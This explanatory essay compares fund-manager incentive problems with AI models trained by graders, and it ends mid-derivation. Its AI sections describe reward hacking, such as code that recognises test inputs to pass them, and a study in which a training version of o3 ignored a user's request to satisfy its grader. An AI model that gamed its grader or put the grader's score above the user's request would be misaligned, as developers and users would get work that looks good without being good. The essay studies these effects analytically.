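# Fund managers, trained AI systems and the pursuit of the evaluation metric over the principal's goals

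## Delegation, benchmarks and graders

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, for work that the principal cannot fully observe. The principal usually judges the work by some measure of results, and the agent may then pursue a good result on that measure at the expense of what the principal wanted. Fund management is among the best documented cases. Investors hand over their savings and judge managers by their returns against an index or rival funds. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem when they train a model by scoring its outputs. Economists have studied fund managers for decades, using data on portfolios, fees, dismissals and changes in law. Most of the direct evidence on whether trained models pursue their scores dates from 2025 and 2026.

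### The principal-agent problem

*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) sets out the standard form of the problem. The principal first fixes a rule that ties the agent's fee to what the principal will be able to observe. The agent then chooses an action that affects the welfare of both parties. If results depended on the action alone, the rule would be easy to write, because the principal could infer the action from the result. But results also depend on luck, which makes this impossible. For example, a patient may recover despite a careless doctor, and a company may lose money under diligent management.

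The problem has two versions. Under hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent did. The usual example is effort. Patients cannot check whether their doctor was as diligent as possible, and stockholders cannot follow every decision a company's managers make. Under hidden information, the principal may see the action but lacks the knowledge the agent acted on, and so cannot tell whether it was the right action. A fund investor faces both versions. The investor cannot observe how much research the manager did before a purchase. Funds publish their holdings, so the investor can see the purchase itself, but not what the manager knew about the company at the time.

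Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, writes the measured result as x = e + ε, where e is the agent's effort and ε is everything outside the agent's control. The agent receives a fixed sum plus a share α of x. A larger share draws out more effort, but it also loads more of the luck onto an agent who dislikes risk and wants compensation for bearing it. The best share in this model is

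α* = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

where r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the luck, and c″ is how steeply the marginal cost of effort rises. Take r = 2 and c″ = 1. A variance of 2 then gives a share of 0.2, and a variance of 0.5 gives a share of 0.5, so a noisy measure calls for a weak incentive. The formula also explains why principals like comparisons. A falling market hurts every fund manager at once. Subtracting the market's return from each manager's return takes out the shared luck, shrinks σ², and lets the principal tie more of the pay to the remainder.

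Even if luck played no part in the results, the measure may capture only part of what the principal wants. Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, a US bank that set its branch managers tight sales goals and checked their performance daily. Some managers opened accounts for customers without the customers' knowledge. The accounts counted toward bonuses and earned the bank about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties and suffered far greater damage to its reputation. Holmström calls such activity manipulation, meaning effort that raises the measured result but adds nothing of value to the principal. In his model, a stronger incentive produces more manipulation.

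### Two layers of delegation in a mutual fund

A mutual fund pools the money of many investors and holds a portfolio on their behalf. US funds held $31.4 trillion at the end of 2025, and 72.7 million households owned shares in them, according to *US Mutual Funds* (2026), a chapter in the annual fact book of the Investment Company Institute, the industry's trade association.

ICI's *How US-Registered Investment Companies Operate and the Core Principles Underlying Their Regulation* (2025) describes the fund as little more than a legal shell, typically with no employees. An outside firm, the investment adviser, runs the portfolio with its own staff, and in most cases the same firm set up the fund. A board of directors oversees the adviser's contract on behalf of the shareholders, who must approve any increase in the management fee by majority vote. Dissatisfied investors can more simply leave,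 because the fund stands ready to buy back their shares at the portfolio's current value.

Delegation involves two contracts. Investors hire the adviser, and the adviser hires, pays and dismisses the portfolio manager who picks the securities. *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Ma, Tang and Wang, 2024), a survey of the research, treats this arrangement as a distinctive feature of the industry, and pay looks quite different in the two contracts.

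The adviser usually collects a percentage of the fund's assets. One study in the survey, by Daniel Deli, found that 93 percent of funds paid their advisers only in this way. Arrow had remarked that doctors' fees don't depend on how the patient fares, although agency theory suggests that they should. The fund adviser's fee is only somewhat closer to the theory, since it rises and falls with the value of the portfolio. Investors in actively managed equity funds bore average expenses of 0.64 percent of assets in 2025, according to ICI's *US Fund Expenses and Fees* (2026). This figure includes administration and distribution as well as portfolio management. Equity index funds, which aim only to replicate an index, offer a cheaper alternative, with average expenses of 0.05 percent. Index funds, including exchange-traded ones, grew from 19 percent of long-term fund assets in 2010 to 52 percent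 in 2025.

The portfolio manager is employed by the adviser, which has much more freedom in what it pays for. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has required funds to disclose the structure of their managers' pay. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2019), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, gathered this information by hand for more than 4,500 funds. An earlier version, Ma, Tang and Gomez (2014), reported that about three-quarters of managers had a performance-linked bonus. Advisers judged performance over periods from one quarter to ten years, averaging three years. They can also dismiss a manager, and poor returns make that more likely.

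### Benchmark, alpha, tracking error and flows

A benchmark is the index or group of rival funds against which investors or employers compare a fund's return. Investors and employers need not use the same one. SEC rules require a fund to show investors its returns over one, five and ten years beside those of at least one broad market index, but let the fund choose the index. The advisers that employ managers more often base bonuses on a comparison with peer funds, and Ma and colleagues report in their survey that about 70 percent of portfolio managers have pay that depends on such a comparison.

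A fund can beat its benchmark and still lose its client money. Suppose the index falls 10 percent in a year and the fund falls 8 percent after fees. A client who began with $10,000 now has $9,200, and the manager can truthfully report beating the benchmark by two percentage points. Those two points may be what the fee was for if the client wanted to be in the stock market for thirty years, but a client who needed the money that December has still lost $800.

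Nor do the two points show that the manager chose securities well. For that, investors need a measure that allows for risk. Jensen (1967), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, derived one in order to estimate the forecasting ability of 115 fund managers, and it now goes by the name of alpha: the part of a fund's return beyond what its exposure to market risk would predict. With the terms slightly rearranged from McGraw Hill's *Measuring fund performance*, the formula is

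α = r_p − [r_f + β(r_m − r_f)]

Here r_p is the fund's return, r_f the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills, and r_m the return on the market. Beta (β) is the fund's sensitivity to the market, so a fund with a beta of 0.7 tends to move seven-tenths as far as the market does. (This α is unrelated to the α in Holmström's pay formula.) Suppose that bills paid 2 percent in the bad year, that the index stands for the whole market, and that the fund's beta was 0.7. The predicted return is 2 + 0.7 × (−10 − 2), or −6.4 percent. The fund returned −8 percent, so its alpha was −1.6 percent. The client could have gotten a return of −6.4 percent, before very small costs, by putting 70 percent of the money in an index fund and the rest in bills. The manager beat the benchmark only by holding less market risk in a year when the market fell. One year is weak evidence, so analysts estimate alpha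 by regression over many periods. The estimate also depends on having the right model of risk.

Tracking error is the standard deviation of the gap between a fund's return and its benchmark's. Two funds can both beat the index by an average of one point a year and have very different tracking errors. A fund that is ahead by one point every year has a tracking error of zero. A fund that is ahead by eleven points one year and behind by nine the next has a tracking error of ten points. A fund with a low tracking error stays near its benchmark, but it is not necessarily safe. A fund that copied the index in the example above would have had almost no tracking error and still lost 10 percent. A low tracking error does protect the manager from the embarrassment of falling far behind the benchmark, which clients and employers use to judge the manager's work.

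The flow-performance relationship is the link between a fund's past return and the money that investors later add or withdraw. It affects the adviser's income because the fee is a percentage of the fund's assets. An adviser who charges 0.6 percent on a $1 billion fund earns $6 million a year. Two extra points of return add $20 million to the assets and $120,000 to the yearly fee. If the good return also attracts new money worth a tenth of the fund, the fee grows by another $600,000. The adviser's largest reward for a good return may come from people who were not invested when the fund earned it.

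Researchers in the 1990s found that the relationship between returns and flows is convex, meaning that funds with superior returns attract disproportionately large inflows while poor funds suffer relatively small outflows. Later studies surveyed by Ma and colleagues attribute part of this shape to investors' cost of collecting and analyzing information about funds. The shape also varies with the client. Mutual fund investors respond more strongly to returns than pension plans that hire managers directly, and investors who buy from the fund company respond more strongly than those who buy through a broker. Flows also depend on factors other than returns. In 2025, investors withdrew a net $1.2 trillion from US equity mutual funds even though the stock market returned 17.1 percent, which ICI attributes mainly to rebalancing and the move into exchange-traded funds.

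Investor flows also connect the two layers of delegation. Using US Census earnings records, Bai and coauthors found that a one percent rise in a manager's average abnormal return over three years went with 5.3 percent more pay. They attribute this link mainly to the adviser's interest in attracting money. In Swedish data, however, pay is only weakly related to returns, and the employer's profits explain much of a manager's pay. Ma and colleagues report both results without reconciling them. How much a manager personally gains from a better score probably differs by country and by firm.

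### How a grader trains a model

A language model produces text piece by piece, computing how probable each possible next piece is. This computation depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers first set by training the model to predict large amounts of existing text. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a process called a grader scores each attempt. For programming tasks, the grader is often a set of automatic tests that the code must pass. Where no such tests exist, developers may use a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

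The training step is mechanical. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at a programming task and four pass the tests. The passing attempts score 1, the others 0, and the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the computer adjusts the parameters in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(y)

where R is the score of an attempt y, b is the average score, π(y) is the probability that the model gave to that attempt, and ∇ marks the direction of change in the parameters that would raise that probability fastest. The four passing attempts carry a weight of +0.75 and become more likely, and the twelve failures carry −0.25 and become less likely. Over many thousands of tasks, whatever tends to score well becomes the model's habit.

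Suppose that one of the four passing programs does not solve the problem but recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. It gets the same +0.75 as the three correct ones, because the tests do not distinguish them. Here the developer is the principal and the model is the agent, and the score, like the sales count at Wells Fargo, measures only part of what the principal wants. But a fund manager reads the contract and acts to earn the bonus, whereas the model receives nothing it could spend, and the scores change the model itself. People disagree about how much this difference weakens the comparison.

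### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

The program that recognizes its test inputs is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grader without doing the intended task. Reward hacking is an act that an observer can often establish by reading the output, whereas reward-seeking is a disposition. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI testing organization Apollo Research and the developer OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model has some representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader will score highly. "Belief" here means information about the grader that the model carries and that affects what it does, and need not imply any inner experience.

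Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race. This was reward hacking, but the program had no notion of a grader, and Højmark and colleagues do not count it as reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model whose grader is sound will do the task properly, because proper work is what scores well. In ordinary training, it may behave just like a model that follows its developer's intention.

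Satisfying the grader and serving the principal require different behavior only when the grader rewards something other than what the principal wants. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number while accompanying data described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model, a late training version of OpenAI's o3, disregarded the user's request to satisfy the grader. This disposition varies in strength and by setting. A model may reason about graders on programming tasks that resemble its training but hardly at all in casual chat. To measure the disposition, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behavior changes accordingly.

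Researchers who study fund managers have the same difficulty. Two managers may hold identical portfolios that stay close to the index, one because he doubts he can beat it and the other because he wants to keep his job. Economists cannot change a manager's beliefs, so they look for differences in incentives, either between managers in more and less danger of dismissal or before and after a change in the law. These comparisons are easier to make because returns, holdings, fees and flows are all on record.

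The evidence on fund managers and trained models raises three questions. First, do managers and models give up something the principal values to get a better score? Second, where this distortion occurred in funds, which contracts and kinds of monitoring reduced it, and which only moved it to something nobody was checking? Third, do the lessons from funds apply to trained models, which earn no salary, have no career to protect, and acquired their dispositions partly from the scoring itself?

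## The view that rewarding a partial measure distorts the work

If a score covers only part of what the principal values, as the sales count did at Wells Fargo, and the score affects how the agent works, the agent will put more work into that part and less into the rest. On this view, a manager's bonus and a model's training step produce the same distortion, so AI developers should be able to learn something about their models from evidence about funds. Economists worked out the argument for human employees around 1990. Computer scientists later applied it to AI, and Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, proved a version that mentions neither pay nor careers.

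### Tasks that compete for attention

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over reformers' proposal to tie teachers' pay to students' test scores. Critics replied that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test. This objection depends on teachers having more than one task. In a model with only one task, the only reasons to weaken an incentive are noise in the measure and the agent's dislike of risk.

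Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1), which the test measures, and higher-order thinking (task 2), which no test measures. The best share of pay to tie to the test is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from a little more effort on each task, and r and σ² are again risk aversion and noise. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how steeply the marginal cost of effort on each task rises, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task adds to the marginal cost of effort on the other. If there is no second task and B₁ = 1, the formula reduces to the one in Holmström's Nobel lecture.

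Now make the test perfectly accurate, so that σ² = 0, and let both tasks matter equally, with B₁ = B₂ = 1. If the tasks don't compete at all, C₁₂ is zero and the best share is 1. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the share is 0.5. If every hour on one task comes straight out of the other, the share falls to zero, and the school should pay a flat salary despite having a flawless test. The trouble lies in what the test leaves out, and a more accurate test of basic skills would not help. (If teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and the test deserves more weight, not less.)

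The same reasoning explains why homeowners rarely write a bonus for punctuality into a remodeling contract, even though completion dates are easy to check. In Holmström and Milgrom's model of this case, a job done without care is worth nothing, and nobody can measure care. Any bonus for punctuality draws all of the contractor's attention to the schedule, so the best contract is a fixed fee, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. The fixed fee works only because the model assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive and will divide it as the client asks.

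Like the teacher, a portfolio manager must divide limited time between tasks. An hour spent researching next quarter's earnings cannot also be spent checking whether a borrower would survive a severe recession. A three-year comparison with rival funds will usually reflect the earnings research, but it will reflect the recession research only if a severe recession occurs within those three years.

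The distortion can also arise within a single task. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) showed that contracts that pay for something other than the principal's objective generally fail to produce the best effort, even from an agent who is indifferent to risk. For example, an auto mechanic who earns a bonus for each completed repair knows which cars need the repair, but the shop counts every repair alike. Before the bonus, the number of repairs may have been an excellent measure of how much good the mechanic was doing. Once the shop pays for each repair, the mechanic has a reason to do repairs that nobody needs. Holmström and Milgrom point out that their model and Baker's are mathematically equivalent, since the same action in different circumstances can be treated as different tasks.

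### A reward function as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares AI reward functions, the rules that assign scores in reinforcement learning, to incomplete contracts. An ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts don't, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers overlook circumstances or decide that covering them would take too much time or money, and they do not know how to turn some goals into a usable training signal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

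They draw a design rule from the teacher example. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. The developer may therefore do better to reward speed less strongly than they could, or to leave an easily measured result out of the reward altogether.

The comparison with contracts also suggests that a machine could do worse than a person under identical terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract says nothing about vases walks around it, because law and custom fill the gap. The mover might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. They also concede, as sceptics of the comparison stress, that people bring their own interests to a job while a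 designer sets the machine's goal. They answer that a conflict of interest appears as soon as the reward departs from what the designer wanted.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) builds a formal principal-agent model of reward design and describes this earlier work as mostly a conceptual framework. An analogy with contracts shows where a distortion might come from, but not that one must occur.

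### Wang and Huang's theorem

Wang and Huang start from assumptions that they expect no alignment researcher to reject:

1. The quality of the work has N dimensions, with N at least two.
2. The evaluation covers only K of them, with K less than N.
3. The agent's division of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort, B, to divide.
5. Each added tool brings new dimensions of quality, including some that arise only when two tools work together.

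The main theorem uses only the first four, and they describe a fund about as well as they describe a language model. Investors want growth, protection against large losses and cash when they need it, but comparing returns with an index measures only part of this. A manager has limited hours, and employers pay bonuses because they expect managers to spend those hours on what earns the bonus. A user wants an answer that is correct, clear and short, but a grader may check only whether it mentions certain facts. The model has limited computation, and training would be pointless if its behavior did not respond to the score.

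The principal's total value is the sum of the qualities, each multiplied by a weight w for its importance. Effort on any dimension raises its quality, with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing a similar sum with different weights:

- measured dimensions: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unmeasured dimensions: (1 − λ)w

Here r is the weight that the evaluation gives a dimension (no longer risk aversion), and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the principal's own goals, drives behavior. Wang and Huang assume only that the agent's choices look like the solution to this problem, not that the agent wants anything. Economists usually treat people the same way. The same equations can therefore describe a manager who wants a bonus and a model whose parameters training has adjusted.

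The distortion index is the effective weight divided by the true weight. It is 1 − λ for an unmeasured dimension and 1 − λ + λr/w for a measured one, which is always larger. The effective weights are therefore out of proportion to the true ones, and with diminishing returns this leads to a different division of effort from the one that is best for the principal. Only one division is best, so any other is worth less to the principal. The proof also shows that the unmeasured dimensions never get more effort than they would under the best division.

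Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between two equally valuable dimensions, and each yields the square root of the effort put into it. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives a total value of 2√5, or about 4.47. If the evaluation scores only the first dimension, with w = 1, r = 3 and λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 for the first dimension and 0.5 for the second. Because returns follow a square root, the agent splits its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, 4 to 0.25, or 16 to 1.

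| | Best division | With the first dimension scored | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on each dimension | 5 and 5 | 9.4 and 0.6 | |
| Measured quality | 2.24 | 3.07 | +37% |
| Unmeasured quality | 2.24 | 0.77 | −66% |
| True value | 4.47 | 3.84 | −14% |

An evaluator who sees only the measured quality would report an improvement of more than a third.

Wang and Huang suggest computing the index before a model is released to predict which qualities will suffer. Effort depends on how the indices compare with one another, so a developer would have to estimate all of them. Wang and Huang's rule that a measured dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort therefore needs correcting. If r in the example were 0.5, the scored dimension would have an index of 0.75 but would still get 6.9 of the ten units, because the other dimension's index is only 0.5.

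### How large the loss is

The theorem proves that there is a loss but does not show how large it is. If λ is 0.1 in the example, effort divides into 6.4 and 3.6 and the principal loses 1 percent of the value. If λ is 0.9, the loss is 27 percent. If λ is zero, there is no loss, but the theorem excludes this case by assumption.

Wang and Huang defend the exclusion by arguing that alignment training could not affect an agent whose behavior ignored the evaluation. But training might change a model's behavior by instilling the principal's goals, after which the finished model would no longer depend on the score. Training would then have been effective even though λ was zero. Experiments are needed to determine whether λ is above zero in a given model, and Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing the model's behavior with and without evaluation.

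The theorem also holds total effort fixed, although incentives are usually offered to increase it. In the example, ten units of effort divided badly produce as much value as about 7.4 units divided well. A bonus that moved a manager from seven well-divided units to ten badly divided ones would therefore leave the client slightly better off. The same goes for training that makes a model much more capable while skewing what it attends to.

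The possible loss also depends on how bad the neglected part can get. In the example, quality cannot fall below zero, so the loss can never exceed 29 percent. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a model in which the neglected attributes can fall much further. A machine improves the few attributes named in its objective, using resources that the other attributes need. The paper identifies conditions under which this eventually pushes the principal's utility below any given level. Roughly, the unnamed attributes must be able to fall far enough, and gains elsewhere must not be able to make up for it. In the paper's illustration, a content recommender that optimizes advertising revenue and engagement quality raises total value at first, then lowers it as diversity and community well-being decline.

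Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for an extremely capable agent that maximizes a fixed score based on outcomes. They also prove that if something limits how hard the agent pursues the score, a suitable score can leave the designer better off, even if it carries little information about the designer's goals. In these models, a partial score can do good up to a point and harm beyond it, but the models do not show where today's AI systems are relative to that point.

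### The claim about tools

AI developers increasingly give models tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. Wang and Huang argue that this makes the distortion grow without bound. They assume that T tools create at least T + aT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where a is the share of tool pairs that interact. If a is 0.2, ten tools create at least 19 dimensions and forty tools at least 196. Evaluators who check the use of each tool separately would then cover at most 53 percent of the dimensions with ten tools and 20 percent with forty. Coverage shrinks toward zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

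That much follows from the assumptions. Wang and Huang then infer that with enough tools the distortion will exceed that of any system with a given level of coverage. They cite "the monotonicity of distortion" in their main theorem, meaning that less coverage always brings more distortion. But the theorem only compares an agent with the ideal at a single level of coverage, so it doesn't establish how distortion changes from one level to another.

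The worked example contradicts the claim. With r = 3 and λ = 0.5 held fixed, the loss is 14 percent when the evaluation covers half of the dimensions, peaks at 20 percent when it covers a fifth, and is only 4 percent when it covers one in a hundred. In that last case, the single scored dimension attracts about 14 percent of the effort, and the rest is still spread evenly over the other ninety-nine.

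The result reverses if the score's weight r increases with the size of the task. If the evaluation covers one dimension and r equals the number of dimensions, the loss is 11 percent with two dimensions, 29 percent with five and 80 percent with a hundred. Wang and Huang's conclusion therefore needs a further assumption about the score's weight. That assumption may be reasonable where a single score stands in for a large task, but they do not state it. They do propose a suitable test, which is to give the same model more tools and see whether the unevaluated qualities get worse.

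Wang and Huang's reply to one objection has a related problem. The objection is that a grader could judge the whole job and give it one overall mark. They count any single mark as covering one dimension, however the grader arrived at it. But if the mark equaled the true value of the work, an agent that maximized it would divide its effort perfectly. A fund's return is also a single number, and it reflects every trade the manager made. Whether a score distorts the work depends on how much it changes when each aspect of the work gets better or worse.

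### The pattern in models trained on checklists

Some recent experiments come close to the situation in these models. Developers often use an AI model to grade answers by checking each one against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and adding up the points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model in this way on medical questions. Its score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria left out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

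*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives an explanation close to Holmström and Milgrom's. A reminder to drink fluids can earn as many points as a correct decision about urgency, and it is far easier to produce. Omissions were only part of the problem. When the experimenters kept the wording of the criteria but gave credit only for groups of criteria met together, the model recovered about a third of the loss. How a score combines its parts can therefore matter as well as how many parts it has, and counting the dimensions it covers misses this.

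Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors in grading from gaps in the rubric. A weak grader gave credit that a panel of stronger models rejected, and the share of this mistaken credit grew during training. A strong grader, which agreed with the panel on about 92 percent of criteria, removed most of these errors. Even with this grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who worked without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. As in the teacher's case, more accurate grading did not protect the qualities that the rubric left out.

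Distortion also occurs among the qualities that are scored. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that as a model's total rubric score rose, its scores on some parts of the rubric fell, and that training favored the qualities with the most criteria.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the harm depended on the task. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model on medical questions but almost always preferred the trained one on writing tasks. Wang and Huang's theorem is compatible with both results because it compares a trained model with the best possible division of effort, not with the model before training.

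## The view that benchmarks serve clients despite their costs

No client can hire the ideal agent of Wang and Huang's theorem, who divides effort exactly as the principal would, so clients and advisers have to choose among flawed contracts. A manager on a flat salary may have little reason to work hard, and a manager who earns a share of the fund's total gains has to bear the market's risk personally. Defenders of benchmarks accept that comparing a manager with an index distorts the portfolio, but they think clients would do worse under the alternatives. They can also point out that the contract isn't a manager's only incentive, because managers have reputations to protect.

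### Reputation as a substitute for a contract

Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, asked how large corporations can work well when their managers don't own them. Shareholders spread their savings over many companies, so they have little reason to watch any one of them. Managers have a great deal at stake in a single firm, because other employers judge their talent by how that firm does. A manager who slacks may lose nothing this year but will earn less later, perhaps at a different company. Fama called this "ex post settling up".

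In Fama's formal example, a manager's wage each year equals what employers expect the manager to produce. Employers can't separate ability from luck, so they give their old estimate a weight of φ and the latest result a weight of 1 − φ. Suppose φ is 0.8 and slacking costs the firm $100,000. The manager's wage is then $20,000 lower the next year and $16,000 lower the year after, with each later cut 80% of the one before. Fama assumes interest rates are zero, so the cuts eventually add up to $100,000 and the manager gains nothing by slacking.

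A manager repays the full sum only over a long career. One with ten years left before retirement repays $89,000 of the $100,000, and one with three years left repays $49,000. If results are noisier and φ is 0.95, even a manager with ten years left repays only $40,000. Fama acknowledged both limits. He also assumed that employers use information about past performance rationally.

Holmström put Fama's idea into a fuller model in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) and found that it holds only in special cases. If ability never changes, employers eventually learn what it is, further results stop affecting their opinion, and effort dwindles to nothing. Young managers, meanwhile, may work too hard, because early results count for most. If ability keeps shifting, effort settles at a level where the manager's personal gain from producing one more dollar is

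β(1 − φ) / (1 − βφ)

where β is the value today of a dollar received next year. When β is 1, the gain is a full dollar and Fama is right. When β is 0.95, it is 79 cents for a φ of 0.8, 49 cents for 0.95 and 16 cents for 0.99. In fund management φ is probably high, since one year's return is weak evidence of skill.

Reputation also creates a problem with risk. Suppose employers think a manager has a 50 percent chance of being talented, and a certain investment succeeds 80 percent of the time for talented managers and 40 percent of the time for others. Success would raise the employers' estimate to 67 percent and failure would lower it to 25 percent. On average it stays at 50. If wages follow the estimate, the investment offers the manager a gamble with no expected gain, however profitable it may be for the firm. A manager who dislikes risk will therefore report that there was nothing worth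 buying. (Herding, or copying what other managers choose, is another way to avoid a revealing test.)

Most of the fund research that Ma and colleagues survey treats career concerns as a source of distortion. One exception is a study by Almazan and coauthors, who found that funds place fewer explicit limits on the investments of managers with stronger career concerns, as one would expect if reputation already restrains those managers. But Holmström's results imply that clients still need contracts for much else, including getting a cautious manager to take risks that the client wants.

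### The pull toward the index

In Holmström's pay formula, subtracting the market's return removes luck that the agent can't control. But a fund manager controls how much market risk the fund takes, so the subtraction also affects what the manager buys. *Portfolio Delegation and the Effects of Benchmarks* (2020), a research note from Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, describes the benchmark as in effect a risk-free asset for the manager, because a fund that copies the index can't fall behind it.

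Suppose pay is a fixed salary plus a times the fund's return plus b times its return over the benchmark. Write x for the dollar amounts that the fund holds in each risky asset, and x_b for the amounts in a benchmark portfolio of the same size. The assets' expected returns above cash are μ, and Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances. Since b times the benchmark's return comes off the manager's pay, the manager gains and loses as if personally holding

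y = (a + b)x − b·x_b

Now suppose the manager has constant absolute risk aversion γ, which means that the manager's dislike of a gamble of a given dollar size doesn't change with wealth. If returns follow a normal distribution, this manager maximizes y′μ − (γ/2)y′Σy, the expected gain less a penalty for variance. The best y is Σ⁻¹μ/γ. Putting that into the first equation and solving for x gives

x = [Σ⁻¹μ/γ + b·x_b] / (a + b)

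The term Σ⁻¹μ/γ is the portfolio the manager would hold on their own account, given the risks and expected returns. The term b·x_b is a hedge, because the deduction for the benchmark grows whenever the index rises and holding the index offsets that increase.

For example, suppose a $100 million fund can buy two unrelated stocks, A and B, each with an expected return 5 percentage points above cash and a volatility of 20 percent. If γ is 5 per million dollars, the manager wants a personal exposure of 0.05/(0.04 × 5), or $0.25 million, to each stock. The benchmark contains only A. The table compares two contracts that each give the manager a total of 1 percent of the fund's return.

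| Fund's holdings, $ million | a = 1%, b = 0 | a = 0.5%, b = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Stock A | 25 | 75 |
| Stock B | 25 | 25 |
| Cash | 50 | 0 |
| Stock A, if the manager expects it only to match cash | 0 | 50 |

Under the plain share, the manager leaves half of the fund in cash. Under benchmark pay, the manager invests the whole fund, but the manager's own exposure to each stock is still $0.25 million. A client who hired the manager to invest in the stock market benefits, and the manager needs no extra compensation for risk.

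It also has drawbacks for the client, because all of the extra investment goes into A, although B is just as good. If the manager comes to expect A to return no more than cash, the fund still holds $50 million of it. That position can easily gain or lose $10 million in a year, with no expected profit to justify the risk. The more a manager dislikes risk, the closer the fund comes to holding b/(a + b) of the index and nothing else.

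How much this pull harms the investor depends on the benchmark. In an example from a Norges Bank Investment Management note, the benchmark is 60 percent equities and 40 percent bonds, but the manager may also buy real estate. Under the note's figures for risk and return, an investor choosing alone would hold 39 percent equities, 27 percent bonds and 34 percent real estate. A manager with the same risk aversion whose pay depends only on relative return (a = 0, b = 1) would hold 81 percent equities, 5 percent bonds and 14 percent real estate. This raises the expected return from 3.7 to 4.7 percent, but also raises volatility from 7.8 to 12.3 percent. If the investor instead used the least volatile mix of the three assets as the benchmark, the manager would choose exactly the portfolio the investor would have chosen alone.

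### Admati and Pfleiderer's objection

In *Does It All Add Up?*, Admati and Pfleiderer (1997) studied managers with private information about returns and concluded that benchmark-based pay is hard to justify. Such pay generally shares risk badly between client and manager, and it doesn't lead to the best portfolio for the client.

The last row of the table shows why. A client pays an active manager to learn facts such as the poor prospects of stock A, but the term b·x_b stays the same whatever the manager learns. According to *Peer versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers*, Admati and Pfleiderer take the benchmark to be the passive portfolio that an uninformed investor would hold. Part of the fund therefore follows a portfolio chosen without the knowledge the client is paying for. In an account of the study for Stanford's business school, Buell (1996) reports that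 this distortion can destroy 20 to 50 percent of the value of the manager's information.

Pfleiderer prefers to pay the manager a plain share of the portfolio, so that whatever hurts the client also hurts the manager. If the client's risk aversion is γ_c and the manager's is γ, a share of γ_c/(γ_c + γ) makes the manager's preferred portfolio the same as the client's. Adding any benchmark then only moves the fund away from that portfolio.

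Admati and Pfleiderer also did not find that benchmarks make managers work harder. The best y in the derivation above does not depend on a or b. Whatever the contract, the manager adjusts the fund until their personal exposure is Σ⁻¹μ/γ, and expects a gain from trading worth μ′Σ⁻¹μ/(2γ) after allowing for risk. If the client doubles a plain share from 1 to 2 percent, the manager halves the fund's positions, from $25 million in each stock to $12.5 million. Better information is worth the same to the manager under every such contract, so none of them gives the manager more reason to look for it.

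### Why each client may still want a benchmark

*Is There Too Much Benchmarking in Asset Management?* (Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues, 2023) reaches a different answer by changing what the manager contributes. In its model, the manager adds to returns by lending out the fund's shares, trading cheaply or supplying liquidity to other traders. This work earns an extra Δ per share and uses ψ per share of the manager's resources, mostly time. The client can't observe the portfolio closely enough to specify it in the contract.

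Let s stand for a + b, the manager's total share of the fund's return. With a single stock, and a benchmark of one share of it, the manager holds

x = (m + Δ − ψ/s) / (sγσ²) + b/s

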